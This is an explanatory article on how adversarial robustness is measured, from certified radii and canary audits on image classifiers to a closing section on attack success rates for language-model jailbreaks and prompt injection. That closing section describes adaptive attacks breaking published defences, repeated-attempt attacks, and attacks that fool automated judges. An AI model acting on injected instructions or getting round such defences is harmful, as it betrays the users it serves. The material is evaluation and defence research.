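|---|---|---|---|
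| 0.25 | 0.486 | 0.562 | 0.564 |
| 0.5 | 0.562 | 0.757 | 0.760 |
| 1.0 | 0.534 | 0.815 | 0.844 |

The margins of the first two records are too small to mean much. Over three further runs, the new method averaged 0.561 at σ = 0.25, slightly below CAT-RS, and 0.759 at σ = 0.5. At σ = 1.0 it averaged 0.843, a clear lead. On ImageNet it scored slightly below the best published results, with 0.529 against 0.532, 0.842 against 0.846, and 1.042 against 1.071.

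A tie would have been enough to support the paper's argument. A method that discards up to 42% of the training images halfway through training matched the average certified radius achieved by several years of research, and the field used that measure to track progress.

At σ = 0.25, discarding images alone raised ACR from 0.486 to 0.515 and barely changed clean accuracy (81.3% to 81.2%). The network was probably failing on most of those images anyway. Adversarial noise alone raised ACR to 0.537 but cut clean accuracy to 76.7%. Most of the loss in clean accuracy at this noise level therefore came from the extra training effort on images that the network already classified correctly.

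The new network is also better at large radii. At σ = 1.0 it certifies 20.6% of images at a radius of 2, compared with 6.0% for Gaussian training. Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made real progress of this kind, but they recommend that it stop using ACR.

### The distribution of p_A

They propose replacing the average certified radius with the distribution of p_A over the test set, estimated from many noisy copies of each image. One model then counts as better than another only if, for every p from 0.5 to 1, it has a larger share of images with p_A ≥ p.

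A tester can use the distribution to predict certified accuracy for a different number of copies without running the network again. Suppose a small device can process only 100 copies per image, with a 1% error rate and σ = 1. An image then needs a p_A of about 0.81 to be certified at a radius of 0.5. The record-setting network reaches that level on 31.6% of test images, so that is its expected certified accuracy, down from 36.5% with 100,000 copies.

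For a fixed σ, this distribution contains the same information as the curve of certified accuracy against radius, because the formula for R converts one into the other. The proposal therefore amounts to going back to the full curve, which brings back the difficulty that led Zhai and colleagues to average. Gaussian training is always best for p_A between 0.5 and about 0.65. At σ = 0.5, the network with the highest ACR is the worst of all for p_A below 0.75. By the new standard, neither this network nor the Gaussian-trained one is better than the other.

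For a fixed number of copies, Sun and colleagues also suggest reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius over all values of σ. The resulting curve can combine results from several networks. In their CIFAR-10 results, the best accuracy at a radius of 0.5 is 59.3%, from a network with σ = 0.25, and the best at 1.5 is 29.0%, from one with σ = 0.5. The first network certifies nothing at 1.5, so a user who can run only one network would get lower accuracy than the curve shows at some radii.

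Three of the same researchers later tried to get both from one system. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) choose σ separately for each image and certify that choice with a second smoothed network. Their main tables list certified accuracy at each radius, without ACR, so the trade-offs are visible. On CIFAR-10 the system certifies 45.3% of images at radius 0.5, against 39.2% for the best earlier method of this type, but its clean accuracy is lower, at 70.5% against 76.5%. In one experiment they use a network from the ACR paper as their specialist for large radii, which is fair because the network is strong there.

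### Averages and medians since 2025

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) still treats ACR as an important quantity alongside certified accuracy. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, and lists the lack of clear criteria for evaluating certification schemes among the field's main gaps.

Some recent papers report the median radius instead of the average. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) gives the share of images with any positive radius, the median radius, and certified accuracy at radii of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. A median is less sensitive than a mean to a few very large radii, and the share with a positive radius shows how many images have no guarantee.

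A median can still depend more on the number of copies than on the model. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses 200 copies per input. On one data set, it reports median radii of 0.456, 0.913 and 1.826 for σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. These are almost exactly the largest radii that 200 unanimous copies can certify at α = 0.001. More than half of the inputs presumably reached this limit, so doubling σ doubled the median. The certified accuracies in the same table are more informative.

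### Planting hard examples

In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) look for weak inputs that an average would hide. They borrowed the idea from privacy research, where auditors plant unusual records, called canaries, in the training data and check what they can learn about those records from the model.

Their audit begins with a reference network trained on the unmodified data. For each training image that this network classifies correctly, they take the gap m between the score of the true class and that of the runner-up. They then estimate how small an attack could make the gap:

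m(x) − ε · ‖∇m(x)‖₁

On CIFAR-10 they select the 500 training images (1%) with the lowest values and change only their labels, each to the runner-up class. They then train a new network on the altered data with the defence under test. If the network predicts the planted label for a canary, they run a 20-step PGD attack that tries to make it predict the original label. For comparison, they measure how often an attack changes a correct prediction on an ordinary test image.

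At 8/255, the results for three forms of adversarial training were as follows. MART is a variant that gives extra weight to misclassified images.

| Defence | Robust accuracy | Attack success on ordinary images | Canaries learned | Learned canaries restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 51.3% | 36.8% | 67.4% | 91.1% |
| MART | 52.7% | 35.5% | 80.6% | 88.6% |
| TRADES | 49.8% | 38.7% | 98.0% | 64.3% |

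The three defences differ by less than three points in robust accuracy but by almost 27 points in the share of canaries restored. With ordinary adversarial training, a perturbation of 4/255 was already enough to restore 61% of the learned canaries.

The audit also covered two certified defences. With randomised smoothing at σ = 0.25, the mean certified radius was 0.449 for regular images and 0.061 for canaries. With CROWN-IBP, which computes bounds on the network's output for all perturbations within an ℓ∞ radius, the means were 0.0459 and 0.0090. No attack restored an original label within a positive certified radius, so the audit broke no certificates. About 4.6% of the CROWN-IBP canaries had a radius of zero, so they had no guarantee.

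A group this small would hardly change the average. If 1% of the images in a test set had a certified radius of 0.061 and the rest had 0.449, the ACR would be 0.445.

### What the canaries measure

The gap between 91.1% and 36.8% is less alarming than it looks, because the attack on an ordinary image turns a correct answer into a wrong one, while the attack on a canary turns a planted wrong answer back into the correct one. If a canary is easy to restore, the network has learned a false label only weakly, which is not obviously a fault. The same applies to at least the CROWN-IBP certificates, which protect the planted label, so a large radius on a canary would guarantee a wrong answer.

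Jung and Szyller ran a control that narrows the interpretation further. They matched each canary used with ordinary adversarial training to an unaltered control image from the training set, with the same class and a similar estimated gap. The trained network predicted the runner-up class for 23.8% of the controls and 67.4% of the canaries. Among the images predicted as the runner-up class, the attack restored the true label for 99.2% of the controls and 91.1% of the canaries. The controls also needed smaller perturbations, averaging 2.82/255 compared with 3.87/255 for the canaries.

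The selection formula had therefore found images that were already close to a boundary, and the planted labels did not create the weakness. Relabelling made the network predict the runner-up class more often. The network learned the planted label more strongly when it was shown more copies of each canary. In a separate experiment, ten copies raised the share of canaries it learned from 17.0% to 60.2%, while the share restored fell from 65.9% to 35.9%.

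With three different reference networks, the share of canaries restored stayed between 89.2% and 90.0%, but any two of the networks had only 125 to 134 of their 500 canaries in common. The audit can therefore show that a defence has a vulnerable group of images, but a single run does not give a reliable list of them.

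## What happens inside the radius, from changed labels to rare failures

A certificate on a canary can guarantee a wrong answer because the auditors planted a wrong label. The same can happen with a correctly labelled image if the radius is large enough for the true class to change inside it. Robust accuracy then counts a network as correct only if it keeps the original label, even when a perturbation has turned a 3 into a 5. An image also counts as one failure whether a single perturbation inside the radius causes an error or trillions do.

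### How far apart the classes are

Risse and colleagues measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between two images of different classes, using 10,000 images from each of these data sets:

| Data set | Smallest distance | Half of it |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.27 | 0.135 |
| German traffic signs | 0.07 | 0.035 |

They treated the full distance as the radius at which any classifier must start to trade accuracy for robustness. At that radius, an attacker can turn one image into the other, so a classifier that is robust on the first must misclassify the second.

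A classifier cannot be robust on two images with different labels once the radius reaches half the distance between them. If two such CIFAR-10 images differ by at most 0.27 in any colour value, the image midway between them differs from each by at most 0.135. The classifier can give that midpoint only one label, so it cannot be robust on both at a radius of 0.135.

The usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255 (about 0.031) is less than a quarter of this limit. For traffic signs the limit is about 9/255, so a radius of 8/255 is just below it and 10/255 is above it. The MNIST radius of 0.3 also looks safe.

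Each limit depends on a single pair of images, so a slightly larger radius might force a classifier to fail on only one image. Adding images could lower the smallest distance but not raise it. The bigger weakness is that these distances are measured only between images in the collection, and a person may see a different class in a perturbed image well before it matches any of them.

The radius alone does not determine how hard a task is. Ding, Lui and colleagues (*On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, 2019) altered the pixel values of MNIST and CIFAR-10 without changing what the images showed, then trained new networks. Ordinary networks stayed about as accurate as before, but the robust accuracy of adversarially trained ones changed considerably. On MNIST digits rounded to pure black and white, a certified training method reached a robust error of 3.00%,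 compared with 37.70% on the original digits. They could not settle whether the distance between classes was a cause.

### Digits that change class

An invariance-based adversarial example is an input perturbed so that its true class changes but the network's prediction does not. Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) found in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that networks trained to resist ordinary adversarial examples, which change the prediction while preserving the true class, were more vulnerable to invariance-based ones than undefended networks were.

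Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested this with human labellers. With f(x) for the network's prediction and O(x) for the label people give, they looked for an image x* such that

f(x*) = f(x), O(x*) ≠ O(x) and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε

People must still be able to read x* as some digit, so an illegible smudge does not count.

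Their automatic attack takes an MNIST digit and finds the most similar digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then changes the original to resemble that digit within the radius. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unmodified. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of labellers agreed on a new class:

| ℓ∞ radius | Automatic attack | Edited by hand |
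|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

None of the unmodified digits changed class. An attack that limited the number of changed pixels succeeded on 55% of digits, typically by changing about 25 pixels.

The customary MNIST radius of 0.3 can therefore change some digits, even though it is well below the limit of 0.44. This also undermines the old argument that people can read such images easily. A person may see a faint stroke in pixels that rounding would still treat as blank.

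Tramèr and colleagues then checked how often several networks agreed with people about the digits that had changed class:

| Network | Radius 0.3 | Radius 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarial training at 0.3 | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS, a defence for MNIST | 0% | 8% |

The percentages are rough because only about 21 digits changed class at 0.3. The second network was not trained for 0.4. Both defences did worse than the undefended network, which also did badly. Binary-ABS's reported robust accuracy at 0.4 was 60%.

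One network had a certified robust accuracy of 87% at a radius of 0.4. On all 100 automatic examples at that radius, it gave the original label 96% of the time, which a standard test would count as success, but it agreed with the human labels on only 63% of them. On the hand-edited digits, it agreed with the human labels 12% of the time. The proof behind the certificate was correct, but it guaranteed only that the network's prediction would stay the same.

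Networks trained at larger radii agreed with people less often. Unlike ordinary robustness, the effect also extended past the training radius. A network trained at 0.2 did worse than an undefended one on invariance-based examples at 0.3 and above.

Such networks can still score well on the test set because MNIST digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white, so a crude feature can be both predictive and very hard to change. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of pixels above one half, which predicts the digit 8 fairly well and survives ℓ∞ perturbations of 0.4 but has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training attack made the networks agree with people more often, though those trained at large radii still did worse than an undefended network.

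They chose MNIST because it was the only image data set on which networks had become robust at large radii. For photographs, they cite evidence from perturbations two or three times the usual size. A perturbation of 16/255 can make a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, and one of 25/255 can reliably fool people on CIFAR-10.

### Attacked photographs that people misread

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues found that perturbations within 8/255 can change an image's label. AutoAttack had fooled their network, which now leads on CIFAR-10, on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three team members and GPT-4 labelled these attacked images and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then labelled the clean versions.

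On average, the people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly. Assuming they would also have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. Under the same assumption, GPT-4's would be 85.31%.

The team called an attacked image valid if two of the four labellers classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most labellers had chosen the same wrong class, and the rest showed no clear object. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

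If people can reach at most about 90% robust accuracy, a network that scores higher on the leaderboard would have to keep the original label on some images that people no longer recognise as that class, as the certified MNIST network did. Higher scores could then mean less agreement with people.

The 90% figure could be too low or too high. Some of the human errors had nothing to do with the attack. Accuracy on the attacked images was 25% lower than on the clean ones, which implies that the average person misread 300 to 400 of the 2,629 images before any attack and about 950 after it. But nobody checked whether people could still recognise the 7,371 images that the network got right. The attack also targeted the network, and one that targeted people directly might cause many more human errors.

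Bartoldson and colleagues also projected how robust accuracy would grow with larger networks and more data, and their curve levels off near 90% as well. They see this as support for the human estimate. But the projection extends far beyond any network they trained, and the human figure comes from three people on the research team, so the match may be partly luck.

To get the corrected score of 79.49%, the team looked for invalid images only among the network's failures, so the correction could only raise the score. Attacks on another network would produce different images, and someone would have to label those too.

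Attacks on robust networks seem especially likely to change what people see in an image. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) explains why with a simplified model. An attack on an ordinary network can exploit features that have little to do with the true class. A robust network relies less on such features, so an attack on it has to change the features people use. If this holds for real networks, the share of invalid images among a network's failures should grow as its robust accuracy rises.

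In a later example, from *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) showed a lecture audience two attacked images, both within 8/255, and a short list of possible classes. The audience took a house for a road and the sea for a mountain, just as the network had. This is weak evidence, because there were only two images and the list included the wrong answers. Fort had also co-designed the defence under attack, and so had a reason to see successful attacks on it as understandable mistakes.

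The note is mainly about an earlier attack on the same defence that could exceed the radius. The attack reduced accuracy to almost zero, but it ran for up to 20 rounds and measured each round's perturbation from the previous round's image instead of the original, so the total could reach 160/255. Fort enforced the limit correctly and measured an accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100, using a stronger version of the defence.

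### How many perturbations succeed

Even where the true class stays the same, robust accuracy does not measure how common harmful perturbations are. Olivier and Raj (2023), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, imagine a defence that removes 99% of the harmful perturbations around every image. Its robust accuracy would still be 0%, the same as an undefended network's.

They propose a measure called adversarial sparsity, which is higher when harmful perturbations are rarer. For ℓ∞ perturbations of a CIFAR-10 image, it works as follows:

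1. Move each of the 3,072 colour values up or down by the full radius at random, which gives a random corner of the permitted cube.
2. Put the values in a random order.
3. Let an attack choose the direction for only the first m values, and leave the rest as they are.
4. Find the smallest m at which the attack succeeds, and average it over 100 random draws.

If k of the 2ⁿ corners are adversarial and scattered evenly, the average is roughly n − log₂ k, so a sparsity of s means that about one corner in 2ˢ is adversarial. Olivier and Raj measured a sparsity of 56.8 for an undefended network and 277 for one with adversarial training, or about one corner in 10¹⁷ and one in 10⁸³. Real adversarial examples cluster together, so these fractions are only illustrations, but they show why random guessing is hopeless even where a search guided by gradients can succeed.

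Some defences with 0% robust accuracy still remove some harmful perturbations. JPEG compression raised the ℓ∞ sparsity from 56.8 to 80.9, and spatial smoothing raised it to 77.7. Neither raised the ℓ2 sparsity. Like robust accuracy, sparsity depends on the attack used to measure it. A weak attack would need more freedom to succeed, which would make a network look more robust.

Sparsity is a poor way to rank strong networks, because Olivier and Raj average it only over images that the attack can break. One network with 65.83% robust accuracy had a sparsity of 202, lower than the 277 of a network with 47.19%. A likely reason is that better training first makes the network robust on images with few harmful perturbations. Those images then drop out of the average, leaving the ones with more harmful perturbations. Olivier and Raj conclude that accuracy should probably remain the main measure for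 strong defences.

For security, a score of zero for their imaginary defence is usually right, because an attacker needs only one perturbation that works. Suppose 2% of permitted perturbations fool an undefended network and the defence removes 99% of them. An attacker guessing at random would now need about 5,000 attempts instead of 50, but one with access to the gradients might need hardly any more steps than before. The defence is useful only against attackers who can't see inside the network and have to limit their attempts.

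### Random noise instead of an attacker

Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a network stays correct under a random perturbation:

PR(x) = P( f(x + δ) = y ), with δ drawn from a chosen distribution

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents this as a middle ground between ordinary and adversarial training, since it requires robustness to most perturbations instead of all.

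Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared 13 training methods on this measure. For CIFAR-10 and uniform noise, three of the results were:

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Noise up to 0.03 | Noise up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 47.07% |
| With random noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 99.12% | 70.48% |
| PGD | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% |

The ordinary network withstands almost 98% of random perturbations at a radius where AutoAttack fools it on every image, so a high probabilistic score is not evidence of security.

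The two noise columns cover only images that each network classifies correctly without noise. If we count the others as errors, the ordinary network is right about 93% of the time with noise up to 0.03, and the PGD-trained one about 84%. With noise up to 0.12, the ordinary network falls to about 45% and the PGD-trained one to about 80%. The ordinary network would therefore be the better choice for slight sensor noise, and the PGD-trained one for heavy noise.

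Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial training generally improved probabilistic robustness more than methods designed for that purpose. They suggest there may be little practical need for separate methods. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) nevertheless proposes a new one, and notes that earlier methods had trouble maintaining standard adversarial robustness. In the PRBench results, one of these earlier methods, which trains on the most damaging of several random perturbations, kept 33.45% accuracy under 20-step PGD but 0.0% under another gradient attack.

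Probabilistic robustness also requires more arbitrary choices. A common version reports the share of images that withstand at least a set percentage of perturbations, such as 99%. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, object that this tolerance level needs its own justification. A finite sample can only estimate the exact percentage, so a tester must also choose a confidence level. The tester must still choose the norm, the radius and the distribution of the noise.

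### A different radius for each image

If some images are closer to another class than others are, the radius could be smaller for those images. MMA training already gives each image its own radius, but it bases that radius on how large a perturbation the network can withstand, not on where the true class changes.

Kim, Parviainen and Malde, in *Measuring Adversarial Robustness using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary*, propose requiring a perturbed image to lie within ε of its original and to be closer to that original than to any other image in the data set. A classifier's Voronoi-epsilon accuracy is the share of images it classifies correctly under all such perturbations. The name comes from the Voronoi cell, the region closer to one point than to any other.

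With ε = 1, the usual rule lets an attacker move a class A point at (1, 1) onto a class B point at (2, 1), so no classifier can be both accurate and robust on these points. Under the new rule, the attacker must stop short of the halfway line at x = 1.5. The regions around different points never overlap, however large ε becomes. When ε is less than half the smallest distance between any two points, the new measure equals ordinary robust accuracy.

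Kim and colleagues proved that as ε grows without limit, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each image the label of the most similar training image, gets a perfect score on the training data. It is the only classifier that does, apart from variants that break ties between equally similar training images differently. But comparing photographs by raw pixel values is a poor way to recognise them, since shifting a picture slightly can change thousands of values. The theorem covers only the training data, so this classifier could do badly on new images.

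The distance still compares pixels, so a 3 that becomes a 5 after small changes may remain closest to the original 3. The rule would then wrongly require the classifier to keep calling it a 3. Tramèr and colleagues proved that it is as hard to construct a distance that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes as it is to construct a perfect classifier, because nearest-neighbour matching with such a distance would solve the whole task.

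### Images that only the network recognises

Salvatore and colleagues (2026) studied the mismatch between networks and people across the entire space of images. For each class, they examined the set of all inputs that a network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network's confidence passed 90%.

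They then estimated how many dimensions the samples occupy, using the variances λ of the samples along their principal directions:

dimension = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the result is 10. The result was also about 10 for photographs of a single CIFAR-10 class. For an ordinary network, it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. Most of that network's samples looked like noise.

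They argue that this explains why adversarial examples exist. A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to almost any image, so a small perturbation can reach it. In their simplified model, the average squared distance from a random point to the set falls from about 500 when the set has few dimensions to about 50 when it spans every dimension.

Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy at 8/255 had lower dimensions, although none had been trained to have them. Robust accuracy at this radius therefore tracks something about how networks treat images far outside it. The dimension was still about 250 for the most robust networks. A network with 71.07% robust accuracy produced a few recognisable images of horses, dogs and deer, all from classes with unusually low dimensions.

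Differences in confidence may account for part of the correlation, which does not establish that high dimension causes weak robustness. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident on correctly classified test images, while ordinary networks are often above 95%. A 90% threshold therefore selects unusually clear cases for a robust network but routine ones for an ordinary network. Photographs are also an imperfect stand-in for human concepts, because people still recognise a cat when slight noise changes the picture in any of the 3,072 directions.

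## Language-model defences measured at a fixed number of attempts

A norm and a radius limit how much an attacker can change an image, but attacks on language models usually have no such limit. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get harmful help that the developer trained the model to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material, such as an email or a web page, that the model reads while working for someone else. The usual score for both is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve their goal.

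Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* why attacks on language models have no limit on how far the input can be changed. Replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog is not an interesting attack on an image classifier, so researchers require the altered image to stay close to the original. But a language model should never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the user wrote. Any input that gets the explanation is a successful attack, so there is no natural distance to measure.

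For language models, the attack success rate depends instead on the number of attempts, the effort put into each one, and who or what judges the answers. In a set of scenarios that each pair a task with an attacker's goal, the share in which at least one of k attempts succeeds cannot fall as k increases, provided the attacker and the judge stay the same. A plot of this share against k is the counterpart of a robustness curve, and a single-attempt success rate is one point on it.

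### One success in a hundred attempts

If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% for 10 attempts, 63% for 100 and 87% for 200. A defence that stops 99% of attempts would therefore probably fail against someone who can try 100 times.

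Real attempts are not independent in this way. Some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, so a failure in one suggests that the next attempt there will fail too. The same 1% average can then lead to very different results:

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% in every scenario | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 10% in one scenario out of ten, zero in the rest | 1% | 6.5% | 10.0% |
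| 100% in one scenario out of a hundred, zero in the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% |

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes the same effect in mathematics problems and jailbreaks. On any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over many problems, that chance often shrinks much more slowly, following a power law, because a few problems have extremely low success rates.

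According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. The simple formula, which assumes independent attempts, predicts 38% for ten and 99% for 100, so it is close at ten attempts and much too pessimistic at 100. The single-attempt figure alone would have greatly understated the risk from repeated attempts.

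Attackers also learn from their failures, which can push their success rate above what the formula predicts. This advantage may run out quickly. AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, found that adaptive jailbreaks of leading models usually succeeded within the first one or two rounds of refinement and further rounds added little. Fixed attack templates succeeded in at most 0.2% of about 50,000 attempts against each model.

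### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks, the kind that had broken many image defences, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

Some of the defences add protective instructions to the model's prompt, some train the model on known attacks, and others use a separate filter or a hidden check. The reported attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, was 2%, but it rose to 96%. Circuit Breakers, a training method against jailbreaks, failed on every test case. PIGuard did best of the four filters, but attacks still succeeded against it 71% of the time.

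For seven of the defences, Nasr and colleagues compared an automated search with a fixed attack template from AgentDojo, a public benchmark of simulated workplace and travel tasks. The search could query the target up to 800 times per scenario. These are the results for five of the defences on two models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini:

| Defence | Gemini, fixed attack | Gemini, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
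|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. Reporting a 0% attack success rate after adding PromptGuard to this model would therefore be correct, but the filter would not be the cause. On Gemini, PIGuard and MELON looked perfect against the fixed attack.

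The search needed a median of only 13 queries before its first success on undefended Gemini. The PIGuard filter raised the median to 46. These medians leave out scenarios in which all 800 queries failed, so they understate the difference. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

PIGuard's resistance also came with a drop in ordinary performance, similar to the loss of clean accuracy in robust image classifiers. With the filter in place, the share of legitimate tasks that Gemini completed fell from 74% to 39%. A filter that blocks that much ordinary work will stop some attacks as a side effect, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep its advantage if tuned to a practical false-alarm rate.

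The search's success rate also depends on how much the attacker knows about the defence. Against MELON on a Llama model, it was 76% with no information and 95% with a full description.

These results can't be used to rank the twelve defences, because the benchmarks and attacks differed between them. They also leave out a promising family of systems that make an agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted material, so hidden instructions cannot change the plan. Nasr and colleagues did not test these systems because their attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They note that such systems suit only some tasks and make agents less useful.

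### People against the automated search

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

That comparison favours the human participants because it counts a scenario as broken if any of them broke it, while the search had only one run. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, and the search beat the other two participants.

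The success rate per submission is even less reliable. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the target, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 43.7% succeeded with Spotlighting. Spotlighting probably didn't help the attackers. Contestants differ in skill and can submit as many weak attempts as they like, so the average depends heavily on who keeps trying.

### System cards with several attempt counts

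When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, a long document that includes safety test results. Some cards now include prompt-injection results for several different numbers of attempts.

VentureBeat reported attack success rates from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. In a coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. A single overall success rate would have hidden both the effect of repeated attempts and the difference between environments.

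The test also appears to have been small. The percentages match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number Anthropic used in its later computer-use tests. If the test had 14 scenarios, a single one would change the result by seven points.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives results on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. The benchmark uses attacks that people submitted to public contests:

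| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

At one attempt, the models were within half a percentage point of each other, but at 15 attempts the first and the last were 5.5 points apart. The strongest model from another developer was at 9.2% with 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%.

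These are large improvements on 2025 models, though the lowest figures are based on very few successful attacks. Fable 5.1's come from five in 7,124 runs. Anthropic has since replaced the model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 are averages over attempts, so they don't show how often an attacker who can keep trying would succeed. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives success rates of 2.94% to 3.77%, depending on the model version, for instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. At 3.77%, if attempts were independent and all scenarios equally hard, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in about 44% of scenarios. If attacks instead succeeded every time in a few scenarios and never in the rest, the share would stay at 3.77% after 15 attempts.

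### A stronger attacker on the same scenarios

The September card also shows what happens when the number of attempts stays the same and the attacker improves. Anthropic used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, on 40 coding scenarios with 200 attempts each. Gray Swan then trained a second version for longer and on more varied attacks. Without the extra safeguards against prompt injection, the results were:

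| Model | Older attacker, attempts | Older attacker, scenarios | Stronger attacker, attempts | Stronger attacker, scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

Sonnet 5 seemed nearly immune to the older attacker, which succeeded in only three of every thousand attempts, but the stronger attacker broke it in 36 scenarios. Opus 5 looks safer than Fable 5.1 against the older attacker and less safe against the stronger one, much as two image classifiers can swap ranks when the perturbation radius grows.

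Part of that reversal comes from how Anthropic deploys the models. When a safety classifier flags a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the valid responses in the first test and about 64% in the second, and it produced the response in every successful attack. Fable 5.1 itself answered 2,826 requests in the second test, and none led to a successful attack. But the classifier had let these requests through, so they may have contained the milder attacks.

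Safeguards can also look much better per attempt than per scenario. Anthropic's probes check incoming material for injected instructions before the model acts on it. Against the stronger attacker, they cut the success rate per attempt on Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%, but the number of scenarios broken within 200 attempts fell only from 38 to 36.

Anthropic calls this test deliberately permissive. The attacker trains on the same scenarios used in the test, whereas a real attacker knows the target system in less detail and risks detection with every attempt. This is a fair objection to reading 38 out of 40 as a forecast. But an attacker can spread the attempts across many people, and Anthropic notes in the card that someone can send the same email to a thousand inboxes.

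### Why these tests are harder than those on images

A classifier's mistake is easy to recognise because the predicted class doesn't match the label. Deciding whether a text is harmful takes judgement, and researchers usually leave it to another language model. Rando and colleagues list several ways this can go wrong. Some judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is useless to the attacker. Attacks can also fool the judge. If a defence filters answers with a model similar to the judge, both will miss the same harmful answers, and the defence will get a near-perfect score.

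The judge's errors also build up over repeated attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful, independently each time. After 100 attempts, it would report at least one success in 63% of scenarios, even if the model never produced anything harmful. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand because their automated attackers sometimes scored highly without achieving the real goal.

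Prompt injection is easier to judge because a program can check whether the agent sent the email or deleted the file. The contest still needed human judges to settle appeals when the automatic check failed.

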